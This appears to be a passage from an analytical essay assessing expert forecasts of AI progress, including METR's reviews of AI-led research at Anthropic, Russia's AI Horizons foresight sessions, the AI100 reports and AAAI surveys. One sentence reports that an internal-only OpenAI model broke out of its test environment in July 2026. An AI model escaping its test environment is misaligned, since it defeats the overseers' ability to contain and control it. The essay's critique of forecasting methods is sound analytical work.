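A year after the interviews, Anthropic published some evidence about its own position on this path in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced a measure of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 records and organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the work, and a separate instance of Claude graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

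In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means it did most of the work from high-level instructions while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none was fully autonomous.

If these grades are roughly right, one company had reached the second stage within a year of the interviews, but not the third. But the grades apply to separate tasks, and a research cycle also requires somebody to choose the question and decide what to try next. Claude could lead most tasks at Anthropic while people still made all of those choices. Another weakness is that the model under assessment did the grading.

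Human supervision became a bottleneck, as participants had expected. By June 2026 Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the constraint.

The effect on the pace of progress is harder to compare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. One of Field and colleagues' participants had proposed a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity as a milestone, but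 that measures researchers' output rather than a company's rate of progress. Field notes that Anthropic's engineers reported writing eight times as much code as they would without AI tools, which probably did not make them eight times as productive.

Field lists top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad among the milestones passed since the interviews, but this did not test foresight, because one participant had already cited the models' results in "the recent IMO". It can be hard to tell whether more ambitious milestones have been passed. Even after studying private data, METR said only that it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). A forecasting researcher among the 25 participants had anticipated this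 difficulty, saying that the more concretely someone defines such a threshold, the less closely it matches the danger that prompted it.

The prediction about internal models is also hard to score. Field cites an internal-only OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July 2026, so companies were running models the public could not use. But OpenAI had already spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, so a fair test would need to measure whether the delay was growing. The interview guide also did not specify how long a company must withhold a model for it to count as internal.

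The interview guide also had no questions about probabilities, so the finding that ten of 20 participants expected internal use is not a 50% forecast and cannot be given a Brier score. One participant came close to giving a date by using METR's task time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They assumed that the horizon doubled every four months and would reach 40 hours after perhaps five more doublings, which implies about spring 2027.

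### Two earlier studies

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with eight researchers about the following five years, conducted for the research organisation Epoch AI. Two expected AI agents to write and run experiments from plain-language instructions, and thought this might automate half or more of their current work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected only modest effects, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% very optimistic.

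That forecast period runs to 2029, but Anthropic's figures already support the two optimists' forecasts. Anthropic found no fully autonomous work, which the middle group can still cite in its favour. METR's central estimate looks too high to fit the pessimists' forecasts, but the bottom of its range looks compatible with them.

Owen's most useful finding is why the pessimists disagreed with the other participants. He described two tasks, implementing a well-defined experiment and fixing a programming error, and asked what would change if AI could do them. Six participants said that AI that could do one or both would speed up their work substantially. The two pessimists doubted it. One argued that researchers doing something new need to write the code themselves, because the decisions they make along the way help explain the results later. So even if all eight had agreed on when AI would manage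 these tasks, they could still have disagreed about when research would accelerate. Epoch AI has since listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current systems automate each one.

In March 2024 other interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to assume that full automation had already happened. The scenario, described in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), gives each employee 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a person, a 900-fold increase in mental labour. The participants estimated that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster, mainly because experiments would still need computing time. Taking automation as given let them discuss how it would affect progress without debating when it would arrive. One participant objected that real AI systems would not have the same mix of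 strengths as people. The interviewers had found all five through their own networks and thought them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

### Secrecy and the interviewer's influence

Researchers at frontier companies know the most about unreleased systems but are the least free to discuss them. Even if promised anonymity, participants may worry about being recognised in a small research community. Field and colleagues' appendix, for example, names one student's university. Access to a company's data only partly solves the problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An outsider interviewing a researcher for an hour will probably learn less than METR did, and cannot tell what the researcher has left out.

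Even frank answers may be unreliable. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey on model use at Anthropic provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

Interviewers also influence the answers they get. Field and colleagues defined research-automating systems broadly to avoid leading participants. But their fourth question was about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superhuman within a year, and the interviewer described it to anyone who had not read it. The interviewer then asked about feedback loops and an "intelligence explosion" before asking for milestones that might indicate a rapid acceleration. Participants had therefore heard a detailed story of very fast progress before they named any milestones. With more participants, the team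 could have put the milestone question first for half of them and compared the answers.

The person who interprets the transcripts may also have a view. In the later essay, Field recommends public hearings where AI companies testify under oath. Field also writes that the interviewees did not disagree about whether recursive improvement was possible, but the original study records two who clearly dismissed it.

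### Interviews that prepare a questionnaire

Organisers also use interviews to decide what to ask in a later exercise, and the AI Horizons project held 32 such interviews. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth, 2026) describes how the polling company Ipsos began its work for a UK government study of AI skills in February 2024 with 22 hour-long interviews with experts from universities, technology companies, trade unions, banks, drug companies and elsewhere. Ipsos used their answers to list issues for the next ten years, then asked them to rate how urgently each issue needed government action and how likely certain developments were. Eighteen experts responded in April and May 2024.

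Interviewing experts before writing a questionnaire can reveal some questions the organisers would otherwise miss. For example, some experts thought the public must learn to recognise AI-generated content. Others thought this skill was pointless because such content would soon be indistinguishable from human work, and they preferred rules requiring disclosure. An organiser who had started with a questionnaire might have asked only how urgently the public needed training.

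But the experts were rating issues that they had largely raised themselves, so it is not surprising that they broadly agreed the issues mattered. Experts who had not taken part in the interviews would have provided a stronger test. Ipsos called the exercise a Delphi study, but it used a single questionnaire after the interviews instead of the repeated rounds of the classic method. The government published the results in January 2026, some 20 months after the experts had answered. By then, the deadline had passed for one expert's prediction that within a year or less people would no longer be able to spot AI-generated content.

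## Foresight sessions that set national and international research agendas

In a foresight session, experts meet in person to discuss where their field is going, and a facilitator records where they agree and disagree. The organisers usually want a list of research problems that a ministry or funding body can act on, and some also ask for dates.

In 2025 Russia's AI Alliance (Альянс в сфере искусственного интеллекта), an industry association, and its international partners held 21 foresight sessions for AI Horizons, a project on what AI technologies would look like in ten years. The results appeared that November in the Alliance's *Горизонты искусственного интеллекта* ("Horizons of Artificial Intelligence", 2025).

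### The study that supplied the headings

The working groups of AI Horizons took their subjects from a study that the organisers call Foresight 2024. Nine of the ten research areas match those in a study that HSE University in Moscow ran with Sber, Russia's largest bank and a developer of AI models. *Identification of National Research Priorities in AI* (Sokolov, Yatskin and Maibakh, 2025) describes the HSE study's purpose as setting the structure and priorities of a national AI research programme and an agenda for a network of research centres.

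The HSE team began by text mining international research articles with its iFORA software, which classified topics as weak signals, emerging trends, mainstream drivers or mature trends based on their significance and how much it grew each year. The team also built a database of public speeches by people such as Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, and queried it using a language model. This added American views to the study. However, it captured only what the speakers had chosen to say in public, at events such as NVIDIA's annual conference, and the team could not ask them follow-up questions.

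The team next interviewed leading scientists, business leaders and officials, and surveyed Russian researchers with an h-index of at least 7 (at least seven papers with seven or more citations each). Participants in foresight sessions then discussed research tasks and regulation, and a final survey validated the most promising tasks. The team started with 11 areas of AI, dropped social questions and applied research, and ended with nine areas containing 113 research problems, or 127 by another count in the same presentation.

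The team judged research fields by four criteria: the chance of a world-class breakthrough, demand from the economy and society, the availability of competent staff, and the availability of infrastructure. The last two depend more on Russia's resources than on AI itself, so a problem could rank low because Russia lacked the computers to work on it, even if everyone expected it to transform the field elsewhere.

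A priorities matrix then compared the fields on innovation potential and commercial promise. Explainability, multimodal language models (which handle images or sound as well as text) and methods of integrating people with machines scored high on both. Alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave in line with human values, had high research value but less immediate use in the market. Sokolov and colleagues recommend the fields that scored high on both as ideal targets for funding. That suits a ministry that wants products soon. But companies already have a reason to pay for commercially promising research, so there is a good case for spending public money on fields like alignment instead.

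The presentation's only dated forecast is that industry will use generative AI twice as intensively by 2030. The forecast has no unit or starting figure, so nobody will be able to check it.

### How AI Horizons collected its judgements

AI Horizons had stricter criteria for choosing experts than HSE's survey. Its formal rule required an h-index of at least 15, plus at least two papers since 2020 at conferences with the top A* grade or a substantial number in highly rated journals. A high h-index takes years to build, so the rule favours established academics over young engineers who train models at companies and publish little. The organisers don't seem to have applied it to everyone, because the named contributors include a public-policy specialist from India and a corporate-transformation manager at an Indonesian telecoms company.

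The project had three stages. The organisers first held 32 in-depth interviews to gather independent assessments. They then held the sessions, from Marrakech in April to Havana and Abu Dhabi in October, often alongside a conference. Each session split into several working groups by research area, which updated the list of research tasks and estimated when researchers would reach important milestones. Finally, the organisers pooled the material, had it checked, and gave each area to two editors, who wrote it up in a standard structure.

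Some of the project's figures don't match. The organisers count 21 sessions, but their list names 22, ten in Russia and twelve abroad. They report that more than 270 researchers from 36 countries took part in the sessions, while the concluding chapter refers to interviews with more than a hundred.

An AI system analysed over 60 hours of recordings, about 400,000 words, and extracted the main themes. The organisers say this made the range of opinions representative, but the analysis could only cover what was recorded. The recordings average about 68 minutes across 32 interviews and 21 sessions, which is short for a session in which several groups talked at once.

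The organisers relied on experts because they wanted current information fast. Development cycles in AI are getting shorter, knowledge quickly goes out of date, and the profile of research changes substantially every year. This is a good reason to ask experts about the present state of AI, where Rowe and Wright thought expertise most useful, but it gives little reason to trust their forecasts for 2035. If research changes that much every year, a task list from 2025 will be badly out of date long before its last dates arrive. The organisers partly accept this, since they call the publication one iteration of a continuing observatory and want to repeat the exercise regularly.

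Альянс в сфере искусственного интеллекта's *The eighth round of the international scientific foresight session on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes one session, held in Samarkand in August. It began with talks by eight researchers and officials. More than 20 experts then discussed future trends, including the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities. One moderator was an official of the international alliance, and the other, from the technology company Yandex, had just given one of the talks.

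The participants had therefore heard eight views, including a moderator's, before the group work began. The IDEA protocol and the nominal group technique avoid this by collecting private estimates first. The Samarkand account records agreement on international cooperation, energy-efficient technology, and balancing innovation with security. Neither it nor the AGI chapter of the final publication gives a date for AGI.

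### What the ten areas concluded

The appendix lists 201 research tasks. The chapters discuss a few of them in detail and end with the editors' conclusions.

| Area | Tasks listed | Examples of tasks | A main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectures, algorithms and mathematics | 33 | Formal rules for combining successful components into new architectures; learning from about ten examples | Language models that propose new architectures could bring a breakthrough |
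| Computing for AI | 14 | Processors modelled on the brain; devices small enough to run large models on robots | New models and algorithms drive the development of hardware |
| Data for AI | 17 | Filtering training data; detecting synthetic content | Poor data quality limits AI |
| Foundation models | 26 | Training equally good models with a small fraction of the resources; models that generate their own training data | Models that understand physics and geometry would be the most important breakthrough |
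| Safety, trust and explainability | 30 | Giving models suitable values; detecting deepfakes | Full transparency without a loss of quality is practically out of reach |
| Narrow AI | 8 | Computer vision that works outside simulators; cheaper language processing | Specialised models suit fields where mistakes are costly |
| Control, decisions and agents | 25 | Robots that combine vision, language and action; sudden changes in behaviour as groups of agents grow | Success depends on moving from simulation to reality |
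| Elements of AGI | 21 | Learning without forgetting; declining to answer when unsure | AGI has no settled definition, and several lines of research will converge on it |
| Human–machine interaction | 23 | Two-way brain–computer interfaces; agents that recognise a user's emotional state | Interfaces are the bottleneck in using AI |
| Society in the age of AI | 4 | Global governance of AI; effects on work and culture | A single global agreement is the top priority |

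Most chapters also give percentages, and many of these are only shares of the task list. In the safety chapter, 27% of topics concern alignment because 8 of the 30 tasks are listed under that heading. In the chapter on agents, 40% of the research concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, because 10 of the 25 tasks do. If the organisers had merged those ten tasks into five, the share would have dropped to 25% without any expert changing their mind. A funder who used these percentages to divide a budget would be basing it on how the organisers grouped the tasks.

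### Which of the dates anyone could score

A chart in the appendix gives two dates for each task, on a scale from 2025 to 2035 and beyond. The breakthrough year is when the organisers expect a major scientific achievement that brings a solution much closer and strongly affects technology and the world. The exhaustion year is when the task counts as solved and nobody expects further fundamental or applied discoveries. The chapters add a few dated statements.

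| Statement from November 2025 | Difficulty in scoring it |
|---|---|
| 55% of tasks in architectures and algorithms will not be exhausted by 2030 | Exhaustion depends on what experts expect in 2030 |
| 79% of computing tasks will see scientific achievements within one or two years | No definition of an achievement |
| 64% of computing tasks have no clear exhaustion date and will matter for many years | No deadline |
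| Agents and continual learning will develop fastest over three to five years, with brain models and combinations of neural networks and logic following later | No measure of development |
| Multimodal systems, especially in robotics, will be a leading research area for the next decade | Several areas can lead at once |
| Breakthroughs in data privacy are possible within a few years (one participant's view) | A possibility that doesn't happen was still possible |

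The first statement corresponds to 18 of the 33 tasks on the list, which implies that the other 15 will be exhausted by 2030. This is bolder than it looks, because the list includes subjects as broad as numerical linear algebra for AI and the theory of reinforcement learning, and subjects of that size are rarely exhausted within five years. An organiser could test the claim by asking a new panel in 2030 whether it still expected discoveries in each of the 33 tasks. But exhaustion combines two events that need not happen together, since researchers can abandon a problem without solving it, and a solved problem can go on producing discoveries for decades.

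The 79% figure corresponds to 11 of 14 tasks and has the nearest deadline, November 2027. The forecast is also very unlikely to be wrong. The editors add that achievements in this area tend to recur, so almost any active line of research could produce one within two years.

Some of the undated tasks would make better forecasts with a year attached. The foundation-model chapter describes training models of the same quality with tens of times fewer resources. A forecaster could name a reference model, a set of tests and a computing budget one-twentieth as large, and ask whether anyone would match the model's scores on that budget by 2030. The chapter on human–machine interaction includes the goal of brain–computer interfaces that respond in under 100 milliseconds, which an engineer can measure. The society chapter includes the goal of a global agreement on AI or an independent international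 body to coordinate governance, and either would be easy to recognise.

Even then, the answers would need probabilities before anyone could calculate a Brier score.

The European Union's science advisers avoided these problems in 2023 by holding a workshop in which 27 participants explored what AI-enabled science might look like in 2035, without trying to date particular advances. Nobody can score such an exercise for accuracy, but a fair test would be whether officials then prepared for possibilities they had overlooked. A date for an undefined breakthrough, as in the Russian charts, gives a funder little more information than an undated possibility would, and its apparent precision may encourage the funder to plan around that year.

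### Energy, data and scaling a year later

The concluding chapter of AI Horizons names shortages of energy and good data as the main limit on progress and lists both among the points the experts agreed on.

The data shortage follows from scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably when developers train them on more data. According to the data chapter, developers have already used everything people have produced in many fields. The chapter calls this the "data wall" and leaves open whether models can improve further.

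They had not reached it. As the previous section described, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as before. This is consistent with the data chapter, which described synthetic data as a way around the wall and reported good progress with it in reasoning, programming and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. In other areas, one participant said, developers depend on human opinion, so human ability sets the limit. METR's finding hardly tests that claim, because well-defined tasks are the easiest to check. A better test would compare progress on such tasks with progress on tasks like judging which of two research ideas is better.

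The chapter on architectures calls energy consumption the main problem of AI today, but gives no figure that later events could contradict. AI's electricity use could rise every year whether power was plentiful or scarce. Better measures would be how long finished data centres wait for a grid connection, or how many training runs a laboratory postpones for lack of power. Some of Field and colleagues' participants also named computing power as a possible limit on progress, but that is further evidence of opinion in 2025 and doesn't measure what happened in 2026.

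The editors also expected simple scaling to give way to other methods. The narrow-AI chapter predicts a greater variety of architectures after an era of enlarging transformers, the design behind most large language models. The foundation-model chapter reports agreement that the future lies in hybrid systems, which combine machine learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning. But the AGI chapter's definition of hybrid includes any model that looks up documents or uses external tools, which the chapter says was already standard practice where accuracy mattered. The forecast had already come true by that definition when it was published, though it remains open if "hybrid" means a model with formal logic built in.

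The editors expected AI to move from passive assistants to agents that act on their own initiative, and this broad conclusion has held up well. Claude led a growing share of Anthropic's research during 2026, which fits the forecast. The forecast was fairly safe, because companies were already using agents when the editors wrote it, and the editors gave no amount or date.

### How disagreement becomes consensus

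The sessions' stated tasks were to identify disputed views and to form a consensus. These tasks conflict, and a standard form tends to favour consensus. Suppose five people in a group of eight expect a breakthrough in 2029, two expect it in 2034 and one thinks it will never happen. A facilitator who has to enter one year will probably write 2029. A Delphi summary would at least give the quartiles, and a list of all eight answers would also preserve the "never".

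More disagreement can be lost at each later stage, as a spokesperson summarises the group's discussion, an AI system looks for common themes across the recordings, and the editors turn these into a chapter. The chapters of AI Horizons report that most participants agree, that the expert community concurs or that there is a consensus, but they don't give how many people were asked or how many agreed. Without these numbers or a stated threshold, a reader cannot tell a unanimous view from a narrow majority.

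Some of the agreement between chapters comes from the editing. The conclusions on agents, on AGI and on human–machine interaction contain an identical sentence about making systems robust and reliable in view of the demand for automation. The three groups did not arrive at that sentence independently, though they may well have shared the concern. The chapters on architectures and on AGI also use similar phrases to describe almost the same task, learning new things without forgetting old ones. Treating such repetition as a sign that several panels had reached the same conclusion would mean counting some evidence twice.

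The checking stage also had limits. In the data chapter, a task about detecting synthetic content has the title of the previous task, which is about privacy. The error is harmless, but it suggests that nobody closely compared the final text with what the groups had said.

The narrow-AI chapter preserves the experts' disagreements best. Some wanted to adapt general language models to every purpose, while others wanted specialised models. The editors quote Shunquan Tan, who thought that a real breakthrough in language models would also solve the listed problems in speech recognition and recommendation systems. They propose a compromise, with specialised models where mistakes have serious consequences and general ones elsewhere. This is sensible advice for choosing a system today, but it doesn't settle whether Tan's prediction is right.

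An edited consensus is useful because a ministry can't use 60 hours of recordings, and experienced editors can discard weak arguments that a simple vote would count equally with strong ones. The organisers could have kept these advantages and still published how many people held each view.

The organisers also missed a chance to measure how the sessions affected opinion. The 32 interviews came first and were meant to be independent. If the interviewers had asked people to predict breakthrough years for the same tasks, the organisers could have compared those dates with the groups' dates, and later compared both with what actually happened. Instead, they pooled the two sources into one dataset.

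### Sponsors, countries and missing laboratories

AI Horizons acknowledges support from the Russian government, its economics ministry and the bank Sber, which also organised the project. Eight of the nine people on the team that produced the final publication work for Sber, and half of the 20 members of the main editorial board are from Russia.

Sponsorship matters most where the subject is policy. The society chapter describes the EU's AI Act as conservative and its requirements as burdensome, and places Russia and China among the countries with a more flexible approach. It quotes an official of Shenzhen's AI industry association as saying that European restrictions have slowed the use of AI, without including a reply. Andrey Neznamov, a managing director at Sber and secretary general of the international alliance, is one of four people acknowledged for their work on the chapter. Many participants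 may sincerely have preferred light regulation, but Sber would have to follow any stricter rules, and without a count of opinions, outsiders cannot distinguish the participants' view from the host's.

The organisers chose the countries partly in response to what they saw as Western dominance of AI forecasting. Alexander Vedyakhin, chairman of the Russian alliance's supervisory board and a senior executive at Sber, said that AI scenarios are "often shaped by Western academic dominance" and leave many nations behind. He is quoted in Gulf News' *AI Alliance Network expands globally with launch of landmark report* (2025), which is paid partner content. The project's map of participants includes Germany, the Netherlands and Spain, along with many countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America, but not the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Japan or South Korea.

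Because of this choice, participants raised problems that a panel in San Francisco might have overlooked, such as the shortage of text in most of the world's languages. One said that synthetic data are absolutely necessary for most local languages, especially in science. Such points may be more useful to a government deciding what to fund in Indonesia or Ethiopia than another opinion on when AGI will arrive.

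The gaps in the list of contributors are more damaging for forecasting. The named contributors include staff of Sber and Yandex but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and those from China work mainly at universities rather than at the companies that build the country's leading models. The people who learn of new capabilities first were therefore largely absent. They may have declined to come, or the organisers may not have invited them.

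The near-absence of frontier-company staff probably affected the conclusions as well as the dates. In Field and colleagues' interviews, academics were more likely than frontier-company staff to think that automating research would take a conceptual breakthrough. Because the project recruited by citation record, and mostly at universities, its participants were likely to say that scaling had reached its limits and that hybrid methods would be needed. They may be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the figure of 270 researchers suggests, because the organisers largely left out the group most likely to disagree.

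## Expert panels and community roadmaps

A sponsor who wants an authoritative view of a field can also appoint a panel. A foresight session usually lasts about a day, but a panel of one or two dozen experts may spend most of a year drafting a text that all its members will sign. Two such texts, AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) and *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019), are now old enough to compare with what has happened since.

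### The first Stanford panel

Stanford University runs the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). It grew out of a panel on AI's long-term future that Eric Horvitz assembled in 2008 and 2009 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to AI100, the panel's questions were too large for a single study, so Horvitz proposed a century-long programme, and Stanford accepted in 2014. A standing committee sets the questions and recruits a new study panel every five years.

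The committee appointed Peter Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin, to chair the first panel, which worked from autumn 2015 to September 2016. Of its 17 members, 13 worked at universities, three at companies and one at a nonprofit institute. None came from DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players while the panel was working.

The committee chose to focus on life in a typical North American city in 2030, after considering a study of one technology, such as natural language processing (programs that handle human language). It left out military uses. The panel then picked eight domains: transport, home robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety, employment and entertainment.

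### The 2016 expectations at the end of 2026

The panel gave no probabilities, and its target year is still more than three years away, so any verdict is provisional. Some of the evidence comes from the study's own third panel, which reported on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists that panel's twelve main conclusions, and *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes its economic findings.

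| Expectation in 2016 | Situation at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Self-driving transport will soon be commonplace | Partly right. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but people still drive most cars |
| Traffic jams and parking problems will become obsolete | No sign of it |
| City-dwellers will own fewer cars and live further from work | Hard to judge, because working from home has also changed where people live |
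| Robots will deliver packages and clean offices, but cost will confine them to narrow jobs | Broadly right so far |
| AI teaching tools will spread in classrooms and homes | Right, though largely through general chatbots instead of purpose-built tutors |
| Police and federal agencies will rely heavily on AI, including predictive policing | "Heavily" has no measure. Los Angeles dropped one well-known predictive-policing program in 2020 |
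| AI will replace tasks more often than whole jobs in the near term | Hard to judge, because the panel did not say how long the near term was |
| AI will lower the cost of many goods and in effect make everyone better off | Not yet visible. The third panel found no effect in macroeconomic data, as Constantin reports |
| Entertainment will become more interactive and personalised | Right, but the larger change is that AI now produces images, music and video itself |
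| AI could improve the health of millions of people | "Could" rules nothing out |

The panel was best at predicting gradual growth in existing uses. It was too optimistic about cars, and it predicted a new pattern of city life based on that one expectation.

The 2016 AI100 panel's largest mistake, which was behind nearly all its others, was to assume that progress would continue to bring more specialised applications. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* records that the panel found no "general purpose" AI in any approach it considered, and observed that each application took years of specialised research. This was accurate in 2016. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, who chaired the third panel, said that powerful general-purpose tools had gone from speculation in 2021 to everyday reality for millions. One chatbot can now teach algebra, draft a contract and write a working program,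 though it wasn't built specially for any of these tasks.

Google researchers published the transformer nine months after the panel reported, so the panel could hardly have named it. But the panel could have given a 10 or 15% chance that a single system would be useful in most of the report's eight domains by 2030, and a city or school board might have planned for that possibility. Without probabilities, the report described only the future that the panel thought most likely.

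Other changes fell outside the eight domains. According to Smith, AI was transforming mathematics, software development and scientific research by 2026. The third panel also concluded that military AI, a subject the standing committee had excluded in 2015, had become a transformative force in active conflicts.

The first panel also wrote that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and probably not even possible, and it found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The second statement was reasonable if "imminent" meant within the next few years. But the third panel wrote that risks once seen as pure science fiction were emerging, which is hard to reconcile with the first panel's confidence.

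### The Stanford reports of 2021 and 2026

The second AI100 panel, led by Michael Littman of Brown University, published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in 2021. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021), Littman said that public conversation had shifted from excitement about AI to concern over its fair and ethical use. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils* also stressed AI's everyday uses and abuses.

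This panel had an advantage over the first because OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks without training for each, in 2020. Even so, the notice for a talk by Wooldridge, in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), lists among its questions why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. The 2016 panel's bad luck in reporting just before the transformer appeared therefore does not fully explain the failure.

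Wooldridge's 12-person panel answered the study's 12 standing questions and compared developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments. It concluded that few people had predicted the current state of AI and that, at the current pace, the next five years should be just as surprising. It also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

The panel still expects the shortage of new, high-quality data and the cost of computing to shift progress towards smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. This prediction will be hard to score in 2031 because longer reasoning also takes computing power. If companies are by then spending ten times as much on computing power for reasoning, readers could disagree about whether scaling has ended or continued in another form.

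Another new panel focused on the present, where expertise is more reliable. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) assesses evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, according to its subtitle.

### The 20-year roadmap

The 2019 roadmap was meant to set research priorities for the next 20 years and recommend ways of pursuing them. Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman led the work for AAAI and the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which represents American computing researchers. Researchers met in three community workshops, one for each core technical area, rather than in a small appointed panel like Stanford's. The organisers then combined the workshop results with findings and recommendations.

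| Priority in 2019 | Situation at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Integrated intelligence: combining separate AI abilities in one system | Great progress. General models handle language, images and code, mainly because of large-scale training and less because anyone joined separately designed parts |
| Meaningful interaction: AI that communicates and works with people | Great progress in conversation. How far users should trust the answers is still in dispute |
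| Self-aware learning: systems that recognise the limits of what they have learned | Partly achieved. Models can express doubt, but still give some false answers confidently |
| A national infrastructure of shared resources and research centres | Partly built. The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced its first AI institutes in 2020 and opened a pilot of shared research resources in 2024 |

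The roadmap has aged well as a list of abilities worth having, but it was a poorer guide to how researchers would achieve them. None of its three technical headings mentions training one large model on ever more data, the method the third Stanford panel credited with the main advances in generative AI. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a forerunner of GPT-3, six months before the roadmap appeared.

The phrase "meaningful interaction" does not specify how much interaction would be enough, so nobody can say, in 2026 or in 2039, that researchers failed to achieve it. A funder could still ask whether the money went to useful work.

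### The AAAI panel and its survey

AAAI appointed another panel in 2024. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 24 experienced researchers worked on it from that summer until spring 2025 under the association's president, Francesca Rossi. Its report, AAAI (2025), has 17 chapters on subjects from reasoning, agents and hardware to geopolitics and the role of universities. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) describes the report's aim as clearly identifying the trajectory of AI research, which does not require giving dates.

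The panel also surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% were academics and 53% were in North America. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reported that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The survey also covered priorities, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

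Only 19% of respondents worked at companies, where researchers tend to expect more from existing methods. This probably raised the share of doubtful respondents (76%) slightly. For example, if 59% of company respondents and 80% of the others were doubtful, the total would be 0.19 × 59 + 0.81 × 80, or about 76%. With equal numbers from the two groups, it would still be about 70%.

Nobody can yet say whether the majority was right, because the question had no deadline and AGI has no agreed definition. The related belief that scaling was bringing diminishing returns is easier to check, and it has held up poorly. TechSpot attributed that belief to researchers and quoted Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who contributed to the AAAI report, criticising "vast investments in scaling". Yet accuracy on OSWorld, which tests whether AI agents can do tasks on a computer, rose from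 about 5% in 2024 to 66.3% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The human baseline is 72.35%.

Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that AI experts had expected too little. In March 2025, the month AAAI published its survey, Todd had predicted that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: training on large datasets, reinforcement learning, more computing while a model answers, and software that lets models act as agents. All four have kept working so far.

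The survey question covered current approaches in general, and all four of these were in use when the results came out, though a doubtful respondent might reply that only the first is scaling in the old sense. If the question is read broadly, the majority's view looks considerably weaker at the end of 2026 than it did in March 2025.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) provides contrary evidence by comparing task time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as ordinary research. It gives little support to the claim that scaling has stopped working, because OpenAI's internal horizon was still growing,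 though more slowly than the extrapolated ones.

### GESDA's three horizons

The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation, publishes the Science Breakthrough Radar, which describes the advances expected in each field within 5, 10 and 25 years. Its entry *AI foundations* expects more robust systems that display causal reasoning within 5 years. It expects new ways of representing knowledge to replace models built on correlations within 10 years, and models that incorporate human values and democratic ideals to become standard within 25.

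Researchers in each field also assess how uncertain its future breakthroughs are, how much those breakthroughs might transform research and society, and how much anyone can do about them now. GESDA combines the answers into a score called Anticipation Potential. The score measures how much attention a field deserves, so a high score doesn't mean a breakthrough is likely or near.

Fixed horizons are most useful when the organisers repeat them. Let T(s) be the year in which the edition of year s expects a breakthrough. Between two editions, the slippage is:

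[T(s₂) − T(s₁)] / (s₂ − s₁)

If the 2026 edition puts a breakthrough ten years off, in 2036, and the 2031 edition still puts it ten years off, in 2041, the slippage is (2041 − 2036)/5 = 1, meaning the breakthrough has come no closer. If the 2031 edition instead moves it to the 5-year column, the slippage is 0 and the forecast is on schedule. An outsider could therefore detect a delay five years before the original forecast date.

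This works only if the editors keep the wording the same between editions. The 10-year expectation includes "deeper causal reasoning", which could describe almost any improvement, and a new edition could replace it with a different phrase. The dates are also very coarse because there are only three columns.

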